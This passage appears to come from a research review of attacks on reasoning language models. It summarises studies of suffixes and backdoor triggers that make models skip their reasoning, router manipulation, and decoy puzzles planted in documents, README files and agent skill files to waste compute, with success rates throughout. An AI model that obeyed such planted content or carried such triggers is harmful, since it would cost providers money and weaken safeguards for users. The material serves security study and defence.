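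*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on thinking made a different agent, Qwen-Flash, more vulnerable to prompt injection in nearly every scenario. In one banking test, the attack success rate rose from 33% to 66%. This may be because reasoning made the agent better at carrying out the injected task but no better at recognising the attack. The o1 models showed a similar effect at low levels of reasoning, in tests where they had to solve a problem before they could give the attacker's answer.

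*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) helps explain how thinking could make an agent either easier or harder to attack. The experiments estimated how much of the variation in an agent's response was already settled when it read the injection. Turning on thinking lowered this share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.46. Part of the decision had moved into the reasoning trace, where the agent could still reason its way into or out of complying. Noticing the injection did not guarantee resistance. Most runs that ended in compliance discussed the injection early in the trace, as did nearly half of those that ended in resistance.

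Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The independence formula again overstates the risk, because if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower measured rate suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

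Attack success rates can vary much more between models than between the thinking settings in these system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. On the same measure, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither report breaks these results down by effort level, so it is unclear how much of Opus 5's advantage comes from its reasoning.

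## Attacks that make a model skip or cut short its reasoning

An attacker who expects a model to recognise a malicious instruction while reasoning can try to prevent that reasoning. The simplest way is to write input that makes the model think less. An attacker can also exploit the end-of-thinking marker, train a hidden trigger into the model, or manipulate the separate program that chooses which model handles a request. The access required ranges from sending a message to supplying the model itself.

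### Persuading the model to think less

Zaremba and colleagues tested a think-less attack on o1-mini and o1-preview, using a prompt human testers had found that reduced the models' reasoning. They used it in a many-shot attack with 64 examples, which was enough to defeat the models when they reasoned very little.

Zaremba and colleagues compared the think-less attack with an ordinary many-shot attack, whose examples only showed a model doing what the attacker wanted. They ran both attacks at several levels of requested reasoning, and the think-less attack succeeded more often. To check that it shortened the reasoning, they also compared how much compute each model used with and without the attack. It greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning and affected o1-preview's much less. The attack also worked better on o1-mini, though they warn that a different prompt might work on o1-preview.

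The comparison used the requested level of reasoning, not its actual length. This suits a developer, who controls only the request. But if an attack cuts high-effort reasoning from its normal 4,000 tokens to 500, the model may be as easy to attack as it would be at a much lower setting, even though the setting is still "high".

The experiment can't show how much of the extra success came from shorter reasoning, because the added text may also have made the attacker's examples more convincing. The attack worked better on the model whose reasoning shrank more, which suggests that shorter reasoning contributed, but the experiment included only two models.

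Zaremba and colleagues also considered whether their other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning. If so, asking for more effort would be a poor defence, because the attack would remove the extra reasoning. In most cases the amount of reasoning barely changed, and in some it increased, so most of these attacks succeeded or failed for other reasons. One weakness of think-less attacks is that whoever runs the model can see that a trace is unusually short.

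### Making the model close its trace immediately

A model can also skip its reasoning if something makes it treat the trace as already finished. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2025 workshop paper that shares only its main title with the 2026 study of trace length mentioned earlier.

Zhu and colleagues first changed the template that formats each request, so that every prompt ended with an empty reasoning trace. Seven openly available models then answered directly on 90 to 100% of AIME 2024 problems, and output length and accuracy both fell by roughly 80%. They call this the *unthinking vulnerability*. It arises because the most likely continuation of a closed trace is an answer.

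Only whoever runs the model can change the template, and for them an empty trace is a useful way to turn reasoning off. An outside attacker has to make the model generate the empty trace itself. Zhu and colleagues did this by adding a short string, or *suffix*, to the user's prompt. For a prompt x and a suffix s, they minimised

L(s) = −log p(start marker, end marker | x, s).

This quantity, L, is small when the model is likely to open its trace and close it immediately. L is about 9.2 if the probability of doing so is 0.01%, and about 0.1 if it is 90%. An algorithm starts with a meaningless suffix, tries replacing its tokens, and keeps the replacement that lowers L the most. It repeats the replacement step until the model skips its reasoning. The search requires access to the model's parameters but doesn't change them.

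When each problem had its own suffix, eight models skipped their reasoning on 86 to 100% of MATH-500 problems and 73 to 100% of AIME problems. Among models distilled from R1, the larger ones were harder to attack. On MATH-500, the minimum number of search steps rose from 8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 170 for the 32-billion-parameter one. But the minimum was only 20 for QwQ-32B, which is also a 32-billion-parameter model.

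A single suffix can also work on many prompts. For each of four distilled R1 models, Zhu and colleagues optimised one suffix on 10 MATH-500 problems. The suffixes worked on 92 to 98% of the other 490 problems and 83 to 97% of the AIME problems.

Zhu and colleagues then optimised suffixes on two of these models and tried them on a third, whose parameters the attacker did not use. The suffixes worked on 75 to 94% of MATH-500 problems and 73 to 83% of AIME problems. All three models came from the same family, so the test is little evidence of whether a suffix would work on an unrelated model. The attacker also has to know which markers the target uses, which is why Zhu and colleagues say the attack cannot currently be applied to closed models such as o1.

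An attack counts as successful in these tests if the model skips its trace, even if its answer is still correct. The suffixes optimised for individual problems reduced accuracy by 27 to 59% on MATH-500 and by 58 to 100% on AIME. These losses are relative, so a 30% loss would lower a score of 90% to 63%.

Skipping the trace did not always make the output short. In one transfer test on AIME, the smallest model skipped its trace on 83% of problems, but its average output length fell by only 35%. Many of its answers probably still contained long working, as in the no-thinking modes described earlier, but its accuracy fell by 88%.

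Zhu and colleagues also tried to defend the smallest model by fine-tuning it on examples in which it started to skip its reasoning but then reasoned in full. This reduced the suffix attack's success rate only from 100% to 76.8%.

Their tests of these attacks measured mathematical accuracy, but shortening a trace can affect safety differently. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini monitored the traces of the distilled R1 models and closed them when the reasoning became risky. On one benchmark of harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate against the 32-billion-parameter model from 46% to 4%. The result depends on how well GPT-4o-mini detected risky reasoning, as well as on the shorter traces. An attacker who immediately closes every trace, risky or not, could have a quite different effect on safety.

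### Interrupting DeepSeek-R1 before it answers

In early 2025, researchers found that certain prompts made DeepSeek-R1 generate a reasoning trace and then return an empty answer. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) appear to have reported the fault first, in *Process or Result?*, a paper on how altered reasoning steps mislead reasoning models. They triggered it by giving R1 a mathematical word problem, then using the resulting trace as the prompt for a new request. Some of these prompts were longer than 5,000 tokens.

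Cui, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, showed that simple arithmetic could trigger the same fault. They called its deliberate use a *reasoning interruption attack*. They generated random arithmetic problems, collected R1's traces and kept those that produced an empty answer when sent back to the model. Finding one took 1.25 searches on average. They collected 25 prompts for each of the four basic operations, then had another language model shorten them to about 60% of their original length.

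The shortened subtraction prompts produced an empty answer in 49 of 75 attempts (65%), more often than the originals, but shortening made the multiplication and division prompts less effective. Token count alone therefore could not explain the fault. Cui, Cai and Wang suspected that the fault depended on the logic of the copied reasoning.

Their success rates may overstate the danger to a real application. They defined the attack as text added to a user's request but tested the attack text alone, arguing that it was so much longer than the request that leaving the request out hardly mattered. In a follow-up study, *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, Cui and Zuo (2025) compressed one prompt to 723 tokens and found that it reliably triggered the fault by itself but failed when they put an ordinary request in front of it.

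The two papers also disagree about the cause. According to Cui and Zuo's summary, the earlier paper's explanation was that the end-of-thinking marker appeared too soon. On that account, R1 skipped its reasoning and started writing the answer, but the answer went into the part of the output reserved for reasoning and left the answer field empty. Cui and Zuo argue that R1 completed its reasoning but never generated the marker, so it never moved on to an answer. Yu Cui is the first author of both papers, so the second partly corrects his earlier work.

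Cui and Zuo tested the earlier explanation in three ways.

| Experiment | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Make R1 generate the marker early | The trace stopped, and the rest of the reasoning appeared in the answer | An early marker produces a visible answer, not an empty one |
| Set a very low limit on the final answer | The number of reasoning tokens barely changed | The text in the reasoning field is not a misplaced answer |
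| Have R1 continue from the trace of a failed run | R1 added nothing, but gave a coherent answer once the marker was inserted | The missing marker was preventing the answer |

The last experiment is the strongest evidence because it started from the reasoning in an actual failure and restored the answer by adding only the marker. The other two are less direct, because the first used a different prompt and the second depends on how DeepSeek's interface applied the limit. None of the three shows why reading a copied trace stops R1 from generating the marker.

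If Cui and Zuo are right, the fault cuts off the answer and leaves the reasoning intact. For a developer, this is much like hitting a hard cap during the trace, since R1 has generated all the reasoning tokens but returned no answer. A simple repair might be for software to detect a response that ends without the marker, insert the marker, as in budget forcing, and let the model answer.

The fault may sometimes occur without an attacker. Cui, Cai and Wang point out that *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* had already described R1 becoming overloaded by long inputs and stopping before it finished reasoning.

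Cui and Zuo also built a shorter attack that does make R1 write the marker early, in the middle of its reasoning. It injects 109 tokens, compared with more than 2,000 on average for the earlier method. The software treats everything after the marker as the answer, although the model is still reasoning. Cui and Zuo call this *reasoning token overflow*. The injected text also poses a vague, difficult problem, so that the reasoning fills the answer field up to its limit. The user receives unfinished reasoning, which a filter that looks for empty responses would miss.

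The same method can expose harmful material, because an early marker moves some of the trace into the part that users see. But the attack depends on how a company runs the model. The marker that worked on DeepSeek's own service had no effect on R1 when two other companies hosted it, because their services recognised a different marker.

### Backdoors that remove the trace

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a trigger instead of searching for a suffix. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on questions with reasoning traces and answers. In some examples, they added a trigger to the question and left the trace empty. The models learned to skip their reasoning when the trigger was present and to reason as usual otherwise. In another version, they trained the models on pairs of responses to prefer the one with reasoning for normal questions and the one without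 it for questions containing the trigger.

The table shows the first method's results with a trigger made of ordinary words. Accuracy losses are again relative to each model's original score.

| Model | Trace skipped, MATH-500 | Accuracy lost, MATH-500 | Trace skipped, AIME 2024 | Accuracy lost, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 97.6% | 22.5% | 100% | 79.0% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 100% | 27.5% | 100% | 70.6% |
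| Distilled R1, 14B | 100% | 33.9% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 99.8% | 27.1% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Marco-o1, 7B | 99.8% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 71.4% |
| Light-R1, 7B | 100% | 31.0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Open-R1, 7B | 100% | 22.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 29.8% | 100% | 81.8% |

Output length fell by 75 to 99%. Seven of the eight models lost much more accuracy on AIME than on the easier MATH-500, which fits the earlier finding that forced answers do the most harm on hard questions.

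Without the trigger, the models still reasoned on at least 96% of problems. This figure measures only whether a reasoning trace appeared, not whether the answers were as accurate as before fine-tuning. If the trigger is made of ordinary words, users may type it by chance and expose the fault.

The extra training that partly worked as a defence against suffixes had almost no effect on the trigger, which still suppressed reasoning 98.2% of the time, down from 100%.

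Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors that target reasoning, that a missing trace also defeats any defence that looks for suspicious steps in the trace. Other backdoors corrupt the reasoning and leave such steps in the trace. Hu, Wu and colleagues consider access to the fine-tuning data the main practical limit on attacks like this one. An outsider usually can't alter a large company's training data, but could publish a fine-tuned model for others to download.

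### Misleading a router

Some applications use a *router*, a small program that estimates how difficult a prompt is and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. If S(x) is the router's score for a prompt x and τ is a threshold set by the developer, the rule is

use the stronger model if S(x) ≥ τ, otherwise the weaker one.

The router has to use little compute, so it is usually much simpler than the models it chooses between. An attacker may be able to fool it even when the models would be hard to fool.

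In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open-source routers. They searched for a short string that the router scored as highly complex, then put it in front of every prompt. To find the string, they repeatedly picked a position in it, tried random replacements there and kept the one with the highest score. They didn't need to include the user's prompt in the search, so they could use one string for all prompts.

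The routers had sent between 43% and 81% of prompts to the stronger model, depending on the router and benchmark, and with the string added they sent 88% to 100%. In six of the twelve combinations of router and benchmark, the string redirected every prompt that had been going to the weaker model. Shafran and colleagues report that the attack also worked on commercial routers and on routers whose details the attacker did not know. Instructing the router to treat a prompt as complex worked poorly, probably because a router scores the text and does not follow instructions in it.

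These attacks increase the resources spent on a prompt, whereas think-less attacks reduce them. They benefit someone who wants to raise a company's costs or get better answers than they paid for. If an application charges 1 cent per question and the stronger model would cost 5 cents to use directly, each question redirected to it gives the user 4 cents of extra value at the company's expense. On school-level mathematics problems, average scores rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the stronger model was better at them. No prompts in these experiments moved from the stronger model to the weaker one.

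Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tried to redirect prompts in both directions between GPT-4o and Mixtral, a weaker open model. They used the same four routers, with thresholds that normally sent about half the prompts to each model. The table shows how often an attacker who could see the router's scores changed its choice. The first two columns use school-level mathematics problems.

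| Router type | Weaker to stronger | Stronger to weaker | Stronger to weaker, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Similarity to past prompts | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

Redirecting prompts to the weaker model was less reliable for every router, especially the one based on a language model. On two other benchmarks, trying to push that router towards the weaker model instead reduced the weaker model's share from 50% to 32.5% and 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding unusual text makes a prompt look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants the stronger model but hinders one who wants the weaker model.

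When the attack worked, it could do serious harm. With the matrix factorisation router, the mathematics score fell from 38.0 to 15.1, close to Mixtral's own score of 14. On the harmful requests, the share of harmful responses rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. Mixtral gave harmful responses to 76% of these requests and GPT-4o to 10.4%, so most of the damage came from the difference between the two models.

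Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. To degrade an ordinary user's answers, the attacker has to intercept and alter the user's prompts, and anyone who can do that could more simply change the question. The scenario with harmful requests is more realistic because the attacker is the user. Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who supposedly knew nothing about the router, and these were generally less successful. But they built these attacks from example prompts selected using the four target routers, so even this test gave the attacker some information about the targets.

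OpenAI's GPT-5 included a router that chose a model for each request. Zhang and colleagues cite news reports that attackers put a short request for a fast reply before a harmful question, which made the router choose a quicker and less secure model. This is the closest example to a think-less attack on a commercial router, but Zhang and colleagues did not reproduce it or give a success rate. Plain instructions failed in Shafran and colleagues' tests, but they may have worked on GPT-5 because its router was designed to respond to such requests.

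An attacker who sent enough carefully chosen requests might also gradually bias a router's later decisions, because some developers retrain routers on the results of real requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes this risk but does not demonstrate the attack.

### Automatic thinking modes and models from 2026

The router experiments chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral, which are ordinary chat models, so the attacks led to a weaker model rather than a shorter reasoning trace. Mode selection in a product such as Claude could have a similar weakness, but there the model itself makes the decision, and it interprets requests much better than a small router does. It can also follow instructions in the text, which might make it easier to manipulate with ordinary language.

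None of the studies of these four methods tested a model released in 2026 or attacked an automatic thinking mode. *RerouteGuard* appeared in January 2026 but used older models. The closest evidence for current models is Anthropic's advice that adding one sentence can change whether Claude reasons on a turn. This is intended when a user or developer adds the sentence. For an attacker to exploit it, the sentence would have to work from inside a web page or document, and the shorter reasoning would have to make a second attack more likely to succeed. Outside researchers could test both conditions without seeing the reasoning itself, because Anthropic and OpenAI report the number of reasoning tokens for every request.

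## Attacks that make a model waste its reasoning

The attacks on o1 sometimes caused nerd sniping by accident. Researchers have since designed slowdown attacks to lengthen a model's reasoning. Depending on the attack, the attacker plants text in material the model reads, sends prompts as an ordinary user would, or alters the model itself.

### Decoy problems in web pages and files

OverThink, the attack by Kumar and colleagues, hides a decoy problem in a document. If R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on question q with document z, the attacker looks for an altered document z* such that

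R(q, z*) ≫ R(q, z),

while the answer stays roughly the same.

The attacker first needs a kind of problem that takes a model many tokens to solve. Kumar and colleagues compared several kinds on three early reasoning models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Decoy | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku puzzle | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
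| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| Abstract pattern puzzle (ARC) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| 2024 mathematics olympiad problem | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| Trick question (SimpleBench) | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |

Olympiad problems took fewer than half as many tokens as Sudoku, even though they are much harder for people. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can check its work on a Sudoku. Every digit either fits its row, column and box or doesn't, so the model keeps finding mistakes, going back and trying again. On an olympiad problem, it often can't check whether an idea is working, so it has less reason to return to an earlier step.

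This explanation is plausible, but the token counts alone can't confirm it. The gap also varies between models. The two OpenAI models used more than three times as many tokens on Sudoku as on olympiad problems, while R1 used only 1.4 times as many.

For most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a made-up system that earns rewards as it moves between a few states. The model has to calculate the expected long-run reward from each state. Like Sudoku, this takes many small calculations that the model can check.

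The planted text also has to give the model a reason to solve the decoy and to leave the solution out of its answer. In one failed attempt, a model reading a murder mystery rejected the calculation as inappropriate and relied on the evidence in the story. In another, it rejected the full calculation as too long and assumed a result. The number of extra tokens the model generates therefore depends on the wording around the decoy as well as on the decoy itself.

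### How much reasoning the decoys added

Kumar and colleagues tested nine models with a generic decoy that an attacker could insert into any document. The table gives average reasoning tokens before and after the attack for six of the models, using 100 questions from each of two datasets, FreshQA and SQuAD. FreshQA contains factual questions, some with answers that change over time, and the model reads long Wikipedia extracts to answer them. SQuAD pairs questions with short Wikipedia passages.

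| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) |

The decoy added a similar number of tokens both times, about 7,300 in one case and 6,600 in the other. The increases were 46-fold and 13-fold mainly because o1 normally needs so little reasoning for SQuAD. For someone paying the bill, the number of added tokens is more informative than the ratio.

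The answers to these factual questions changed little. On FreshQA, o1's accuracy was 91% without the decoy and 95% with it, and on SQuAD it was 100% both times. Accuracy changed more on MuSR, a set of stories that require several steps of reasoning. Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, about seven more wrong answers out of 50, though it rose on another MuSR task. A decoy is therefore more likely to go unnoticed when the user asks for a simple fact.

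The paper's summary, text and results give several different maximum increases, which come from different tests.

| Increase | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 13× | o1 on FreshQA, generic decoy |
| 46× | o1 on SQuAD, generic decoy |
| 12× | o4-mini on one kind of MuSR story, generic decoy |
| 27.7× | GPT-5 on FreshQA, optimised decoy written for the particular document |
| 12.7× | A coding agent with a decoy in its instructions, average |
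| 45.1× | One coding request, from 215 tokens to 9,693 |

The summary also mentions a 17-fold increase for coding agents, but no average in the detailed results is above 12.7.

The 27.7-fold figure combines two improvements over the generic decoy. One is to fit the decoy to the document, so that solving it seems necessary for understanding the text. On GPT-5, this raised the increase from 6.4-fold to 24.2-fold. This result and a similar one for R1 contradict Kumar and colleagues' statement that generic decoys cause the larger increase. Fitted decoys take more effort to write, so they make most sense for a page that many people will read.

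The other improvement is an automated search, in which a language model reads the decoys that have used the most tokens so far and proposes new ones. The attacker tries each new decoy several times, because the same decoy can produce traces of very different lengths. The attacker then averages the logarithm of the token counts so that one unusually long run doesn't dominate. The search raised the generic decoy's effect on GPT-5 from 6.4 to 21.2 times, but it was too expensive for Kumar and colleagues to repeat across all their models and datasets. It also made the attack easier to notice, since with the strongest decoy R1's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and its score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 80%.

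The attacker may not need to test the decoy on the target. A decoy optimised on o1 increased R1's reasoning 12.0 times, slightly more than one optimised on R1 itself (10.5 times). But a decoy optimised on o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9 times, so a smaller model from the same company isn't necessarily a good substitute for the target.

Lowering o1's reasoning effort reduced the number of tokens an attack added but did not prevent the attack. Under attack, o1's reasoning rose from 350 to 4,940 tokens at low effort, from 750 to 7,310 at medium and from 810 to 10,180 at high. Low effort had the fewest added tokens but the largest relative increase, to 14.3 times the normal amount. A developer who switched from high to low would halve the reasoning on attacked requests, but the model would also have less reasoning available for difficult legitimate questions.

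Newer models used more tokens under attack than older ones from the same company. On FreshQA, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 tokens compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 used 3,610 compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. At the $50 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues list for Fable 5, the reasoning for one attacked question would cost about 20 cents. Newer models may work more thoroughly on any problem they take up, so this comparison doesn't show that they are worse at recognising decoys.

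### Images and coding agents

Pictures can also make a model reason for longer. Kumar and colleagues showed models pictures of everyday objects and asked simple questions, such as what one should know about apples. Some pictures were plain, while others added unusual art styles, unrelated comparisons or labels in several languages. The busier pictures raised average reasoning from 900 to 2,000 tokens for GPT-5 (2.2 times), from 1,200 to 1,800 for Claude Sonnet 5 (1.5 times) and from 1,400 to 3,800 for Kimi K2.6 (2.7 times).

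This is weaker evidence of waste than the text results. The test used only 15 plain and 15 busy pictures, and an infographic about apples gives a model more to discuss than a photograph does. All three models also wrote longer answers, so some of the extra reasoning probably went into describing the picture.

Kumar and colleagues attacked coding agents by putting decoys in a project's README file, its code, and a *skill file*, which tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. They then asked the agents to build small games and applications. Each cell below gives reasoning tokens, then output tokens.

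| Agent | No attack | README | Code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 / 2,657 | 729 / 8,955 | 752 / 7,471 | 795 / 9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 / 2,495 | 319 / 6,464 | 253 / 5,314 | 622 / 10,545 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 / 182 | 8,716 / 403 | 7,269 / 1,398 | 9,175 / 389 |

Decoys in code and README files increased Claude Code's reasoning tokens by factors of only 1.1 and 1.4, but increased its output by factors of 2.1 and 2.6. Kumar and colleagues observed that agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy, which moved the wasted work out of the reasoning trace and into the output. OpenCode did most of this work in its trace. A developer who monitored only reasoning tokens would miss much of the wasted work in Codex and Claude Code.

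Every agent passed all the unit tests, with and without the decoys, so checking the finished program would not reveal the attack either. The comparison can't show which agent software is safest, because each agent ran a different model.

### Prompts sent by a subscriber

An attacker with a subscription can send the model a laborious problem directly, so there is no user to deceive and the answer doesn't need to be correct. Liu and colleagues studied this case in *ReasoningBomb* and set three requirements for a practical attack: a short prompt must produce a very long response, the prompt and response must look ordinary enough to pass filters, and the attacker must have an efficient way to search for stronger prompts.

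They measure the first requirement by the amplification ratio. If the model always generates up to a limit of C tokens, then

amplification ratio = C / prompt length.

With an output limit of 32,768 tokens, a 60-token prompt that reaches the limit has an output-to-prompt ratio of 546, and a 375-token prompt has a ratio of 87. Both prompts make the model generate 32,768 tokens, but the longer one gives the provider another 315 tokens to process. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shortest prompt that reaches the limit costs the provider most, which doesn't follow from the ratios. Short prompts help an attacker who pays for input or can send only a little of it. Liu and colleagues' attacker has a subscription with usage counted in messages, so a few hundred extra prompt tokens make hardly any difference.

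The second requirement rules out prompts that cause obvious repetition in the response, and many older methods, which search for strings that look like gibberish. Liu and colleagues therefore train a language model to write puzzles in ordinary English, and penalise it for drifting too far from its original writing style.

### Predicting the length instead of measuring it

An attacker can look for prompts that waste reasoning by sending many candidates to the target and seeing which produces the longest response, but the search slows down as it finds stronger prompts. Liu and colleagues timed seven prompts of increasing strength on an open 32-billion-parameter model. The weakest took 23 seconds and the strongest took 191. In an hour, an attacker could test about 154 prompts like the weakest, but only 19 like the strongest.

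Liu and colleagues avoid this by predicting the length before the model writes anything. When a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, from which it generates its response. They first ran a collection of puzzles to completion on the open model and recorded the length of each trace. They then trained a small neural network to estimate

log(1 + number of reasoning tokens)

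from the hidden state after the last token of the prompt. The logarithm keeps the few longest traces from dominating the training. The attacker still has to collect slow measurements once, but can then score any number of new prompts without generating a response.

The predictor can be inexact because training depends only on which prompts in a group are better than the others. On new puzzles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the true lengths, and it correctly ordered 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. It did about as well on a different model, Qwen3-32B. These figures exclude traces that reached the 16,384-token limit, so they don't measure how well it ranks the most extreme prompts.

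Liu and colleagues report that scoring a prompt takes 0.2 milliseconds. That figure probably covers only the small network, since reading a prompt with a 32-billion-parameter model should take longer. The advantage would remain even if scoring took a tenth of a second per prompt, because the time doesn't grow as the attack improves.

Liu and colleagues train the attacker model with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1, using the predicted length as the main reward. A prompt that exceeds the length limit gets no reward. They also reward prompts for differing from others in the same group. Without this reward, the model learned to produce almost the same puzzle every time, which a provider could easily recognise.

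### How much of the effect comes from training

Liu and colleagues tested three versions of the attack, with prompt limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, on ten models. The table compares them with ordinary questions and with puzzles written by the attacker model before any training. Generated tokens include both the reasoning and the answer.

| Prompts | Average prompt length | Average tokens generated | Amplification ratio |
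|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 32 | 1,158 | 36 |
| AIME 2024 problems | 123 | 11,926 | 97 |
| Untrained attacker, thinking on | 170 | 12,201 | 72 |
| Untrained attacker, thinking off | 270 | 13,904 | 51 |
| ReasoningBomb, 128-token limit | 60 | 17,096 | 287 |
| ReasoningBomb, 256-token limit | 181 | 18,759 | 104 |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token limit | 375 | 17,570 | 47 |

The two headline results, 18,759 tokens and a 287-fold amplification, come from different versions of the attack. The version with the 287-fold amplification generated about 9% fewer tokens than the version with the 256-token limit, so it would do slightly less damage to a provider even though its ratio is nearly three times as high.

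Most of the effect didn't require the new training method. Asking an untrained model for a difficult puzzle produced prompts that took 11 to 12 times as many tokens to answer as SimpleQA questions. Training increased the better of the two untrained results by 35%. Ordinary competition problems used nearly two-thirds as many tokens as the strongest attack, so a provider would find it hard to tell an attacker from a mathematics student by token count alone.

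Output length also varied widely between models. With the 256-token limit, MiniMax-M2 generated 30,924 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 24,701 and GPT-5 generated 6,783. The overall average also includes the two models without a separate reasoning phase, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which generated 4,148 and 2,688. The results for the commercial models are less certain because Liu and colleagues tested them on only a tenth of the attack prompts, about 15 per version.

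The share of tokens used for reasoning also differed. Claude's interface counted only 6,933 of its 24,701 tokens as reasoning, so most of the work appeared in the answer. Another attack, AutoDoS, makes models write long answers rather than long reasoning traces. It produced an average of 11,585 tokens, of which only 1,187 were reasoning, and needed prompts of more than 5,000 tokens.

The groups behind OverThink and ReasoningBomb each tested the other's attack and found it much weaker than their own. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the generic OverThink decoy produced an average of 7,928 tokens, fewer than AIME problems did. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on o1, ReasoningBomb increased reasoning about 1.1 times, compared with 14.6 times for OverThink.

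These results may depend more on how the attacks were tested than on how strong they are. OverThink places a distraction inside a document, whereas ReasoningBomb prompts are complete questions. A model reading a document for a user may not need to solve a puzzle that would take it thousands of tokens if the user asked it directly. OverThink's results also varied greatly between models in Liu and colleagues' tests. It produced 31,498 tokens on MiniMax-M2 but only 1,067 on R1, and it did better than every version of ReasoningBomb on GPT-5.

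### Other ways to search for costly prompts

The access an attacker needs depends on the search method. The *excessive reasoning attack* uses the target's parameters to optimise a suffix, so it is mainly limited to open models. Kumar and colleagues report that it produces up to nine times as many reasoning steps. ReasoningBomb needs the parameters of one open model, but not the target's. With *black-box* methods, an attacker only needs to send prompts to a model and see its responses.

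*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box method that uses a *genetic algorithm*, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. The method splits each mathematics problem into premises and a final question. The algorithm then swaps questions or premises between problems, deletes a premise, or adds one from elsewhere. For example, it might pair a train's speed and distance with a question about the price of apples.

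The algorithm scores each broken problem by running it on a model. The score is

f = α × length + (1 − α) × hesitation,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, length is the number of reasoning tokens, and hesitation counts words that suggest doubt or self-correction. Both are measured relative to the average of the current group of problems. The best problems survive unchanged, and the others have a better chance of contributing to the next round if their scores are high. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the hesitation score worked better than searching for length alone.

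The method increased output length by up to 26.1 times on MATH, a set of competition problems. Wang and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It produced longer outputs than hand-made problems with missing premises, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning models often identify a missing premise but keep working. The 26-fold figure is a maximum relative to the original problems, so it isn't comparable with ReasoningBomb's average across ten models.

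A genetic search is slow because it has to generate every response in full, which ReasoningBomb's predictor avoids. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by running the search on a small open model, and the resulting problems remained effective against large commercial models. Kumar and colleagues object that the problems are visibly mangled and that a consistency check could catch them. This objection is reasonable for the most obvious mismatches, but the check would also have to let through ordinary questions that happen to be incomplete.

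ThinkTrap, from 2025, is another black-box attack. It represents prompts as points in a simplified numerical space, tries one, and uses the response to choose the next. The attacker needs no parameters from the target but has to query it repeatedly. Kumar and colleagues note that this is slow and leaves a pattern that a provider could detect. Wang and colleagues describe ThinkTrap's prompts as hard to read, while Liu and colleagues classify them as natural enough to meet their requirement.

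CatAttack requires much less work at the time of attack, because the attacker has already found short, irrelevant remarks by searching on a substitute model and only has to add one to a question. According to Kumar and colleagues, this more than triples the chance of a wrong answer. CatAttack is more useful for causing errors than for running up a bill unnoticed. Its prompts led to an average of only 4,628 generated tokens in Liu and colleagues' tests, and it reduced o1's accuracy from 100% to 80% in Kumar and colleagues' comparison.

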